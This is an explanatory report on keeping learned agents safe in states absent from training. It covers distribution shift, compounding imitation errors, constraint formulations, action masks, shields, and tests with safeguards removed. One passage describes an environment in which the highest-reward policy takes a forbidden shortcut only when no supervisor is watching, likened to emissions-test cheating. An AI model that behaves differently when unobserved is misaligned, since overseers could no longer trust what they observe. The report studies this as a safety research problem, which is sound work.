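# Safe behaviour of learned agents in states not encountered during training

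## How an agent comes to face states it was not trained on

A learned agent repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action, using a rule it acquired from practice or from examples. Such agents fly drones, balance walking robots and carry out tasks on websites. Designers usually take care to prevent harm while an agent is learning, but the safety they achieve may not last when the agent meets situations that its training never contained. Anyone deciding whether an agent is ready for use must therefore assess its safety in those situations too.

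One example of a learned agent is a robot that delivers parcels inside an office building. Its state is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next, including its position, speed and load, and the doors and people nearby. Its actions are commands to the wheels. After each action it receives a reward, a number the designers chose to express what they want. They might give +50 for reaching the right desk and −1 for every step on the way, the values that *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses in its small test worlds. The policy is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward of an episode, which here is one delivery run.

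The robot cannot know what an action does before trying it, so it spends part of its training exploring. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that do not seem ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment. This is when a robot first drives into a glass door, so designers add safeguards such as a penalty for near misses or a shield, a program that replaces dangerous commands. After training, the robot is deployed, for example in a hospital. There it will meet novel states, which are absent from its training and differ from the familiar ones in a way that matters for safety. An unfamiliar ramp counts because it could tip the robot over, but blue walls instead of white ones do not.

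### Five ways in which deployment differs from training

Researchers describe such problems as Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. A distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in training and deployment, can arise from most of these parts, from the robot itself or from the people around it.

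In the mildest case, the rules stay the same but rare states become common. Floors and wheels behave as before, but the crowded lift lobby that occurred once a month in the office now occurs every hour. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a benchmark for this, in which obstacles and goals cluster near the centre of the map in training and near its edges at evaluation. The probability of a location at evaluation is proportional to exp(αd), where d is its distance from the centre. The experiments use α = 0.5, so each extra unit of distance makes a location about 1.65 times as likely. One possible correction for such a shift is to give more weight to the training examples that are more common in deployment. Amodei and colleagues point out that the variance of this correction becomes very large, even infinite, unless the training and deployment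 distributions are close. The correction also can't account for situations that never occurred in training, because there are no examples of them to reweight.

When the dynamics change, the same action in the same place has a different result. For example, the hospital's polished floor lengthens the braking distance, or a door that was always open is now shut. Even very small changes can make a policy fail. In the "lava world" of Leike and colleagues, the agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, which is moved by one cell in the test. A policy that memorised the path walks into the lava. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar pair of grids, with a gate that is open throughout training but closed in deployment until the third time step. Freeing a single cell counts as a major shift in that paper, since the agent has seen only one layout. Another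 layout would hardly be novel to an agent that had trained on many.

The robot may also get a new task. If it carries hot soup instead of parcels, a fast turn that used to be safe can scald someone. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that adapt to new tasks during deployment without changing their parameters, under a safety budget that the user sets. It warns that hazards nobody modelled remain a risk. Some new tasks are much closer to the training tasks than others. Researchers usually test agents by holding back some goal locations from training, and *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding* distinguishes new settings within one family of tasks from a real change of distribution. Good results in new settings within a family are weak evidence of how an agent will behave after a real change of distribution.

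In the remaining two cases, the building need not change. An agent can reach unfamiliar states through its own errors, as when one wrong turn puts the robot in a service corridor where nobody ever drove it. It can also face them when people stop supervising it. Leike and colleagues built an environment in which a supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes. The agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut when the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise, and it can observe whether the supervisor is there. The policy with the highest reward takes the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent, but the designers want the agent to take the long way every time. The paper compares this to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. Supervision can also leave a gap in the agent's experience even if the agent never perceives the supervision. If a guard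 always stops the robot a metre short of the stairs, the robot gets no experience of the stairs.

### How errors compound

Of the ways an agent can reach unfamiliar states, its own errors have the most developed theory, which comes from imitation learning. Designers record a teacher, such as a person driving a robot by remote control, and train a policy to predict the teacher's action in each recorded state. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, observed that this breaks the ordinary statistical learning assumption that examples in use come from the same distribution as examples in training, because the policy's actions help determine which states it sees next. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) identifies this feedback as the root cause of several classic difficulties in the field.

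Suppose that the policy errs with probability ε per step on the teacher's states, that an episode has T steps, and that a step costs between 0 and 1. The result, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it, is

J(agent) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost of an episode. The reasoning is short. Until its first mistake the agent visits only states that the teacher also visits, so the chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is at most ε (taking ε as equal for all steps). After that mistake the agent may be somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. A mistake on step 1 spoils T steps, a mistake on step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The sum is εT(T + 1)/2, which is no larger than T²ε and grows with the square of the episode length.

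If the delivery robot errs on one decision in a thousand and never finds its way back from the service corridor, the expected number of wrong steps is as follows.

| Steps per run (T) | If each error stays isolated (Tε) | If the robot never recovers | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the time the robot spends lost. A robot can choose the correct action at 99.9% of the steps in the teacher's recordings and still spend over a third of a long run lost.

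The bound is often loose. This is trivially true once T exceeds 1/ε, because the total cost of a T-step episode cannot exceed T. More importantly, many mistakes are recoverable. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε, and if the teacher can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the run. With u = 3, the 100-step robot loses at most 0.3 of a step. For this bound, however, ε must be the error rate on the states that the agent itself reaches, and lowering that rate generally requires collecting the teacher's corrections in those states.

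Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that even plain copying of recordings can avoid the quadratic growth. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to what the teacher did. The policy's shortfall in reward relative to the teacher then grows only linearly with episode length, provided that the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, the family of possible policies includes the teacher's, and one set of parameters serves all time steps. On a simulated walker and on the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards scaled so that longer episodes were worth no more, the shortfall did not grow. If each time step has its own parameters, the quadratic growth returns. This fits the finding in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth without further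 assumptions, even one that may query the teacher as it learns.

For machines with continuous commands, on the other hand, the formula can understate how fast errors grow. A learned steering angle almost never equals the teacher's exactly, so an ε that counts mismatches is close to 1 and the bound is too loose to be useful. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), errors can grow exponentially with episode length even when the machine's own dynamics are stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats this result as definitive evidence that changing the learning procedure alone cannot remove the problem. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* also reports that recordings that cover the state space well avoid the growth, and gives preliminary evidence that more complex policies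 may do so too. The simulated walker of Foster and colleagues also has continuous commands, and its errors did not compound. That result on one walking task does not rule out exponential growth on other machines, so it is worth testing for on the machine at hand.

Agents that run on language models have a similar problem, because they read their own earlier output before each new step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates how often agents failed by repeating earlier mistakes until the run degenerated, based on a manual reading of annotated failures. This happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in text form) and 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping). These figures are rough because deciding which steps were correct on these tasks is partly a matter of judgement.

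### Safe exploration and distributional shift as separate problems

Amodei and colleagues listed five practical research problems concerning accidents in machine learning, two of which cover the subject of this report. *Safe exploration* is the problem of keeping exploratory actions from doing harm that outweighs what the agent learns from them. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that may experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. *Robustness to distributional shift* is the problem of making an agent behave well when its inputs differ from those of training. The same robot might use harsh factory-floor cleaner in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen an animal. On new inputs, they want a system to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

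Solving the exploration problem need not make an agent safe in states it was not trained on, as a practical fix described by Amodei and colleagues suggests. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to override its policy and gain height whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. A helicopter with this override may finish training without a single crash, but the rule does not protect it from power lines, and the policy has not had to learn to stay clear of the ground. Some exploration methods deliberately narrow the agent's experience. One that Amodei and colleagues describe lets a quadcopter fly freely only where there is ample time for a rescue, so low flight is as unfamiliar at the end of training as it was at the start. If the safety check is itself a learned system, it may fail silently on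 unfamiliar data, at the same moment as the policy.

An agent can also explore unsafely and still behave safely in new states. For example, one that crashed ten thousand times in a varied simulator may cope well with a new building. Leike and colleagues therefore used separate environments to test safe exploration and behaviour in new states. In the island environment, which tests exploration, a robot must never touch the water, even while learning. It receives its distance from the water at every step, so an algorithm can pass by relying on that reading. The lava world, which tests behaviour in new states, provides no such reading, and the lava moves between training and testing.

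### What "safe" can mean

A claim that an agent is safe can mean that no catastrophe ever happens, that harm has a low probability, or that the average cost stays under a limit. A catastrophe here is an outcome so bad that it must not happen even once. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety into three levels. At the strictest level, the system satisfies every constraint at every time step. At the second, it satisfies each constraint with at least a set probability. At the lowest, the designers only encourage safety, for instance with a penalty, or bound the expected total cost of an episode. Bounding the expected cost gives the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit.

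Constraints at the same level can differ in whether their probability applies to a single step or a whole episode. Brunke and colleagues attach the probability p to each time step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) includes among seven common formulations a "joint chance constraint", which covers the whole episode. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, only 37% of thousand-step episodes are free of harm.

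The chance of entering any unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe states, a fact Wachi and colleagues use, because every episode that contains harm contains at least one such state. An expected number of 0.01 therefore guarantees a chance of harm of at most 1%. An expected number of 1 guarantees nothing, because every run may include one unsafe step, or one run in a hundred may include a hundred of them. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that a constraint on the average is not equivalent to one on probability. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most research on safe reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft constraint, so a reader who finds that an agent "satisfied its constraints" should check whether they were soft or hard. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using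 Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) considers soft constraints adequate for exploration in simulation and for violations from which the system can recover, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit. It reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as collisions of self-driving cars and breaches of voltage limits in power systems.

The choice determines what data an evaluator has to collect. To estimate an average cost, the evaluator runs the agent many times and takes the mean. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the largest cost possible in a run. Mestres and colleagues derive a bound for training, part of which concerns the constraint's value. If that value lies between −1 and 1, and the estimate must be within 0.01 of it with at most a 5% probability of failure per update, this part requires about 88,000 runs at each policy update.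 With a tolerance of 0.1, it requires about 880. The failure probabilities add up over the updates, so keeping the total at 5% across 100 updates with a tolerance of 0.01 requires about 180,000 runs per update.

Runs without harm are direct evidence that the probability of harm is low. If the chance of harm were 1% per run, 300 independent runs would all be free of harm only about 5% of the time, so 300 runs without harm support a claim that the chance is below 1%. Supporting a claim that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

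No number of clean runs can establish that a catastrophe is impossible. The evidence has to be an argument from a model of the machine and its surroundings, and Brunke and colleagues say that such guarantees depend on the assumptions built into the formulation. The evaluator must then check those assumptions, such as those about the heaviest load, the slipperiest floor and the fastest person who might step out of a doorway.

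Novel states weaken all three kinds of evidence. The averages and probabilities that Mestres and colleagues constrain depend on the starting states, the policy and the transition probabilities, so a change in any of these produces a quantity that the earlier runs did not measure. A proof that assumes a dry floor does not apply to a wet one. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) reports that, in simulated diabetes treatment, policies that met their safety constraints in training frequently violated safety requirements on patients they had not seen.

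## Choosing a safeguard for the exploration phase

A safeguard in the exploration phase limits the harm an agent does while it learns. It also changes which situations the agent encounters and what the learning algorithm records about them, so it largely determines what the policy can learn about danger. Penalties intervene least, because the agent can still take any action. Action masks remove some actions before the agent chooses, and shields can override the action it chooses. Stronger safeguards usually require more knowledge of the machine and its surroundings before training begins.

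### Penalties and constrained training

The simplest safeguard subtracts points from the reward whenever something harmful happens. The designers of the delivery robot then have to decide how many points a near miss should cost. If they set the penalty too low, the robot accepts near misses in exchange for faster deliveries. If they set it too high, it may learn to stay at its charging station. In a constrained Markov decision process, they instead state how much harm they will tolerate. Each step t has a cost c_t as well as a reward r_t, and the problem is to

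maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d.

Here π is the policy, E is the average over episodes, d is the cost limit, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Values of γ below 1 give later steps less weight. If each near miss has a cost of 1 and γ = 1, then d = 2 allows an average of two near misses per delivery run.

One way to solve the problem, as Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, note, is to use Lagrangian methods, which fold the constraint into the objective. The agent then maximises

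J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. For the adjustment, the algorithm measures the average cost Ĵ_C of recent episodes and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d)),

where η is a small step size. Suppose that d = 2, η = 0.1 and the robot averages six near misses per run. The price of a near miss then rises by 0.4 at this update, and it keeps rising until the average falls to 2.

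This procedure guarantees nothing about any single run. The penalty rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so early runs can be much more harmful than the limit suggests. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues add that such methods may have to violate the constraints to learn a safe policy, which makes them unsuitable for training directly on a physical machine. However, they need only a cost signal and a limit, not a model of the surroundings. The learner also records its own action together with what that action caused. A simulated robot that has hit many glass doors has first-hand data about them that the stronger safeguards would have kept it from collecting.

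A penalty can also fail because dangerous behaviour earns reward. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a task in which an agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. Agents trained with a strong penalty and no shield learned policies that were unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield that used the exact transition probabilities, the figure was 4.5%, but the average reward fell from about 30 to 20. The penalty was fixed, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would have kept raising it, so the result is stronger evidence against fixed penalties than against constrained training.

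### Action masks

An action mask removes dangerous actions before the agent chooses. Suppose that the delivery robot stands at the top of some stairs, and its policy gives probability 0.5 to driving forward, 0.3 to turning left and 0.2 to turning right. If the mask removes driving forward, the other two probabilities scale up to 0.6 and 0.4. In general,

π_mask(a|s) = m(s,a) π(a|s) / Σ_b m(s,b) π(b|s),

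where m(s,a) is 1 if the mask allows action a in state s and 0 if it does not, and the sum runs over all actions b.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compute the mask m from the risk of each action in each state, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The mask allows actions whose risk does not exceed a threshold. Their example code calculates risk over the next 15 steps and sets the threshold at 5%. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, the mask allows only the least risky ones.

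With a 5% threshold, the risk over a whole episode can exceed 5%. The calculation assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after the present action, but the agent may take another 5% risk at the next step, and these risks accumulate. The length of the look-ahead also affects safety. In another task from Brorholt and colleagues, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. Shields with a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer allowed the dangerous road, and 40.1% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe.

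The designers must supply a model of everything that affects safety, a definition of "unsafe", a threshold, and a rule that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. The model can omit everything else, so a model for avoiding stairs needs the robot's position and speed but not the address on the parcel. Pranger and Könighofer automate much of the other work and treat writing this model as the remaining requirement. Designers who don't trust their probabilities can replace chance events with an opponent that always chooses the worst outcome, which gives a worst-case guarantee but usually blocks more actions.

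Brorholt and colleagues require a less complete model. The designers need to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and the shield estimates each probability as a range while the agent explores. If an action's chance of harm is estimated at 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. Trying the action would narrow the range, but a cautious shield prevents this. The algorithm therefore picks a random action at 5% of steps, even if the shield would block it, so harm during training remains possible. On the gravity task, the cautious version ended with about 4% unsafe episodes, close to the fully informed shield's rate, but earned less than half as much reward.

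Masks are harder to apply to continuous commands because there are too many to list. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes scaling the range of commands down to the safe part. If the robot's speed command runs from −1 to 1 and only −0.4 to 0.4 is safe, a command of 0.5 becomes 0.2. The method requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range, so it can rule out many safe commands.

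With an ordinary mask, the action the learner records is the one the machine performed, but the learner gets no records of masked actions. A Q-learning algorithm, which estimates the future reward of each action, therefore never gets an example to correct its estimate for driving forward at the top of the stairs. That estimate depends on its starting value and on what the network has learned about driving forward elsewhere. The mask keeps the robot off the stairs, but the policy does not learn from it to avoid them.

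### Why a shield must act before the limit

A shield checks each action after the agent proposes it. Machines have momentum, so intervening when one is about to cross a limit would be too late. A robot that needs half a metre to stop from full speed cannot stop in time if it is still at full speed 30 centimetres from the stairs.

Engineers therefore distinguish the states that satisfy every limit now from a smaller set of states in which the agent can continue to satisfy them. A set C of states within the limits is a *control invariant safe set* if, for every state s in C, at least one available action leads to a next state that is also in C. If disturbances such as wind or a slippery floor can affect the agent, the next state must be in C for every disturbance up to an assumed bound. An agent that starts in C can then stay there indefinitely. The shield blocks every action that could take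 the agent out of C.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used a pendulum that the agent must keep within 1 radian of upright. The agent can apply a torque u between −15 and 15. With their constants, the angle θ and the angular velocity ω change at every 0.05-second step as follows:

ω′ = ω + 0.05(15 sin θ + 3u)

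θ′ = θ + 0.05ω′

The backup controller pushes against the lean with a torque of −(32/π)θ, capped at 15 in either direction. Suppose that the pendulum is at 0.9 radians and falling outward at 1 radian per second. The backup torque is then −9.17. These equations give the following angles in radians for four choices of torque:

| Torque now | Next angle | After another step with the backup controller | After another step at full reverse torque |
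|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.017 | limit already crossed | limit already crossed |
| 2 | 0.994 | 1.044 | 1.008 |
| 0 | 0.979 | 1.015 | 0.977 |
| −9.17 (backup) | 0.911 | 0.881 | 0.838 |

A torque of 5 would push the pendulum past the limit immediately, so the shield applies the backup torque instead, which leaves the pendulum at 0.911. A torque of 2 would leave the pendulum at 0.994, within the limit, but moving so fast that even the strongest reverse torque could not stop it from crossing. A shield that checked only the next state would allow this torque and then have no safe action left.

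Hamilton and colleagues' formal definition of the safe set is weak because it requires only that the next state be within the limits. Their pendulum shield applies a stricter test. It simulates the proposed torque followed by up to 100 steps of the backup controller, and blocks the torque if any simulated state crosses the limit.

### Shields with a backup controller

A backup-controller shield checks each action the agent proposes, performs it if it passes, and otherwise hands control to the backup controller. To check an action, the shield can look up the next state in a safe set that engineers computed in advance, or it can simulate the backup controller each time, as in the pendulum example. Computing the set in advance makes the check fast during training, but some methods of computing it are practical only for machines with few state variables. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement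 Learning*, one of these methods, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, is infeasible with more than four. Simulation avoids this computation but takes time at every step.

The quality of the backup controller determines how much the agent can explore. Applying no torque at 0.9 radians would be safe if full reverse torque followed, but the pendulum's backup controller pushes too weakly to recover, so the shield must block that action. With a stronger backup controller, the agent could visit more states near the limit at no extra risk. Braking may be a sufficient backup for a wheeled robot, but a drone would fall if it stopped its motors.

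If the model covers everything that can happen and every episode starts in the safe set, the shield prevents all violations during training. The model can be simpler than the real machine as long as its assumed disturbances are large enough to cover the difference. Assuming larger disturbances makes the guarantee more robust but shrinks the safe set.

### Shields that make the smallest safe correction

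Handing control to a backup controller can change an action a great deal. In the pendulum example, it turns a push of 5 in one direction into a push of 9.17 in the other. A minimal-correction shield instead finds the safe action closest to the agent's proposal:

a_safe = the action b that minimises ‖a − b‖, among all b that keep the next state in C.

If full reverse torque is available at the following steps, the safe torque closest to 5 is about 1.49. It takes the pendulum to 0.991 radians, where only full reverse torque at the next step keeps it within the limit, by less than 0.0001 radians. This correction changes the agent's action as little as possible, but any error in the model would defeat it. Practical shields therefore include a margin for disturbances.

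One way to build such a shield is to write a *control barrier function* h(s), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The shield keeps the rate of change of h at or above −αh, where α is a positive constant, so h can fall only slowly when it is close to zero. For example, suppose a robot's wheels respond instantly and h is its distance from a wall in metres. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot can approach the wall at up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, and at up to 0.25 metres per second from half a metre away. Finding a suitable h is difficult for machines with complicated dynamics.

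The shield that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used on a small drone plans ahead. At each step it searches for a sequence of commands that would bring the drone to a region that engineers know to be safe, with the first command as close as possible to the agent's proposal. It sends only that first command to the drone and plans again at the next step. The designers must supply an approximate model of the drone, a bound on the model's error and the safe final region. They must also start episodes in states from which a safe plan exists, so the training procedure draws starting states at random and discards those for which the search fails.

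Both kinds of shield can prevent violations equally well, so the choice between them depends partly on how well the agent learns. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared masking, replacement of unsafe actions and minimal correction on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five algorithms with ten random seeds each. None of the safeguards allowed a violation, whereas the unshielded agents still committed some after training had converged. Replacement gave the highest average reward and intervened least. The main comparison replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, but a backup controller combined with a penalty was also among the best methods.

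This may be because minimal correction sends many different unsafe proposals to the same few actions at the edge of the safe range, so the agent tries these actions more often than those in the middle. Hamilton and colleagues give a related explanation for their own results, which is that a backup controller intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent explores more freely before that and collects more varied data. These results come from simulated control tasks, and the ranking could differ on a machine where random safe actions are costly or uncomfortable for passengers.

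### What the learner records when a shield intervenes

When the shield intervenes, the machine performs a different action from the one the agent proposed. The learning algorithm needs a record of the state, action, reward and next state, so the designers must decide which of the two actions to record. In the pendulum example, the agent proposed a torque of 5, the shield applied −9.17, and the pendulum ended at 0.911 radians. The reward formula of Hamilton and colleagues gives about 4.0 for this step, and their penalty for an intervention is 1.

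| Record | Torque entered | Reward entered | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's proposal | 5 | 4.0 | Pushing outward near the limit brings the pendulum back |
| The proposal with a penalty | 5 | 3.0 | Pushing outward near the limit costs reward |
| The corrected action | −9.17 | 4.0 | Strong reverse torque brings the pendulum back |

The first record is accurate about the pendulum and shield together but would be badly wrong about the pendulum alone. The second penalises the proposed torque of 5, so the agent has a reason to stop proposing it. The third is accurate about the pendulum but omits that torque, so the agent may go on proposing it. A fourth option is to store the penalised proposal and the corrected action as separate records.

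The learning algorithm restricts the choice. An on-policy algorithm learns only from actions that its current policy chose, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that it must record the action the agent proposed. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from actions from other sources, including a shield. In the quadrotor experiments of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and minimal correction. Recording the corrected action helped only with minimal correction and made replacement worse.

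A penalty can also reflect how dangerous the proposed action was. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract from the reward an amount proportional to the square of the correction, which gave the best results in their experiments. If the closest safe torque is 1.49, a proposal of 5 needs a correction of 3.51 and a proposal of 2 needs one of 0.51, so the penalty for the first is about 47 times as large. The agent can learn from this difference which direction is safer, whereas a fixed penalty would be the same for both proposals. The final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

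The policy can learn from these records that certain proposals reduce reward, but none of the records includes a state beyond the limit. Hamilton and colleagues describe a way to partly fill this gap, but left testing it to future work. When the shield blocks an action, its simulation can also estimate what the action would have caused. The learner would then receive a second record in which a torque of 5 leads to 1.017 radians, without the pendulum ever going there. The estimate is only as good as the shield's model, but the designers already trust that model to decide which actions to block.

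Someone who plans to remove the shield after training has good reason to record penalties or simulated failures, because the policy will have to recognise danger without it. This matters less if the shield stays on, although an agent that keeps proposing blocked actions can still move jerkily and perform poorly.

### Expanding outward from a known safe region

Some methods need less knowledge at the start. The designers mark out a small region they know to be safe, and the agent enlarges it as it collects data. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* classifies these methods as offering probabilistic guarantees, because they can occasionally fail to detect an unsafe action.

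In a typical version, each state has a safety value g(s), and the state is safe if g(s) is at least zero. For the delivery robot, g might be its margin against tipping over, which it can measure in whatever state it occupies. A statistical model, often a Gaussian process, uses these measurements to give every state an estimate μ(s) and an uncertainty σ(s), which grows with distance from the measured states. The robot may enter a state only if the cautious estimate μ(s) − βσ(s) is at least zero, where a larger β means more caution. It goes to an uncertain state that passes this test, takes a measurement and updates the model, which expands the region it may enter. The robot must also check that it can get back, since a safe state may have no safe way out.

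These predictions depend on an assumption of smoothness, namely that nearby states have similar safety values. One precise form of it sets a constant L such that

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

If the robot's safety margin is at least 0.8 where it stands and falls by at most L = 0.2 per metre, every place within 4 metres must be safe. This assumption is reasonable on a gentle ramp but fails at a staircase, where the margin stays high up to the top step and then drops abruptly. The designers could raise L to 2 per metre, but this would guarantee safety for only the next 40 centimetres, and a sheer drop would still violate the assumption. Since they must choose L before the robot explores, they need some prior knowledge of how abruptly danger can begin.

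The shield of Brorholt and colleagues makes no such assumption. It estimates each action in each state separately, so trying an action in one state provides no information about the same action in a neighbouring state. An expanding region avoids many of these trials but still stops before dangerous states. Its learner records only actions the robot took in places the model judged safe. If a safe part of the building lies beyond an unsafe strip, the robot may never see it in training.

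### Accidents and the agent's own objective

All of these methods assume that the agent reaches hazards by accident, and they either prevent this or penalise it. One objection is that they ignore how an agent explores in pursuit of its own objective. When an algorithm explores by adding random actions to a safe policy, designers need only check that the surroundings can tolerate an occasional random action. That check is no longer enough when a single learned policy both performs the task and decides what to investigate, because the policy seeks information that serves the objective it has learned, which may not be the one the designers intended.

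Suppose every destination desk in the office had a blue lamp, and the robot learned to drive to blue lamps. In the hospital, it might explore the corridors efficiently and become better at finding lamps, but nothing in its learned objective would lead it to test whether a desk without a lamp was the right destination. A shield against stairs and collisions would not reveal the mistake either.

One reply is that this objection combines two kinds of exploration. Across training episodes, a human-designed algorithm usually decides what to try, for instance by adding randomness, and the agent does not weigh the value of the information. Within an episode, the policy itself may gather information, as when the robot looks down a corridor before choosing a route. In machine learning, "safe exploration" ordinarily means avoiding harmful mistakes, even accidental ones. On this view, exploring for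 the wrong objective is a separate problem and should have its own name. A counterargument is that "accident" is unclear, since an engineer could call any unintended failure an accident, and that the boundary between the two kinds of exploration blurs when an agent keeps learning during deployment.

The reply is convincing for the safeguards described here. A shield checks every action the same way, whatever led the agent to propose it, so a robot with a mistaken objective still cannot drive down stairs that are in the shield's model. But the shield covers only the hazards its designers specified, and a mistaken objective is not among them. To find the error with the lamps, the designers would have to put some lamps where there is nothing to deliver and send the robot to some desks without lamps.

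## Testing the agent with the safeguard switched off

Two different policies can both get through training without an accident if a shield blocks their unsafe actions. One delivery robot may have learned to stay away from stairs, while another drives at them every time and the shield stops it. The designers can tell them apart by running each policy without the shield.

### Comparing the same policy with and without its safeguard

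To run the test, an evaluator freezes the policy so that it stops learning, then runs it many times with the safeguard on and many times with it off. The starting states, tasks and dynamics stay as they were in training. If they changed too, the evaluator could not tell which change had caused a failure. Runs without the safeguard belong in a simulator, or somewhere a mistake does no damage. The difference

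D = S_on − S_off

measures how much the policy depends on the safeguard, where S is the success rate or any other score for which higher is better. If D is close to zero, the policy performs as well without the safeguard, at least in familiar conditions.

A shield can also help an agent that never trained with one, so a large D does not prove that training with the shield caused the dependence. The evaluator needs a comparison group of agents that trained without the shield, tested in the same two ways. Two agents trained by the same procedure can differ in whether they learn to avoid the stairs, so each group should contain many agents trained from different random seeds. The seed sets the network's initial weights and the random choices made during exploration.

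A different experiment trains a second policy from scratch without the shield and compares the two finished policies. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, appear to have done this with agents that choose both a command and how long to hold it. On three simulated machines, the agents trained with a shield held their commands 1.27 to 1.84 times as long on average, which reduces communication. This comparison shows what the shield contributed to learning, but not how the shielded policy would behave with its shield switched off.

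### Dependence on shields in spacecraft docking

In an early systematic study of agents' dependence on shields, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, shield and training record. They then ran each agent 100 times with the shield and 100 times without it.

Their clearest case of dependence on the shield was a simulated two-dimensional docking task. The agent starts 100 to 150 metres from another spacecraft and must come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The shield enforces a speed limit that falls as the agent gets closer, v ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205d, where v is the speed in metres per second and d is the distance in metres. At 125 metres the limit is about 0.46 metres per second. The results below are for PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, with a shield that simulates its backup controller at each step.

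| Training | Success, shield on | Success, shield off | Drop | Speeding steps per run, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 144 |
| No shield, penalty for speeding | 0.91 | 0.93 | −0.02 | 1 |
| Shield, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 148 |
| Shield, penalty for interventions | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 148 |

Agents trained with the shield and no penalty docked in 92% of runs with the shield on and 34% with it off. However, the success rate of agents that had never trained with a shield also fell, from 73% with one to 27% without. Most of the 58-point drop therefore reflects the direct help that the shield gives any agent that has not learned to slow down. The difference between the two drops, about 11 points, is a better estimate of how much dependence training with the shield added. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the dependence to training with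 a shield, but these figures only partly support this.

Penalising interventions reduced the drop to 0.27 but did not remove it, possibly because the penalty was small. Each intervention reduced the agent's reward by 0.001, while a successful docking earned 1, so the 108 interventions in an average run took away only about 0.11. Unshielded agents lost at least 0.1 for every step above the speed limit, and they learned to keep to it. The comparison between the two groups therefore does not separate the effect of the shield from that of penalty size, since the unshielded agents' penalty was at least a hundred times larger. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to future work.

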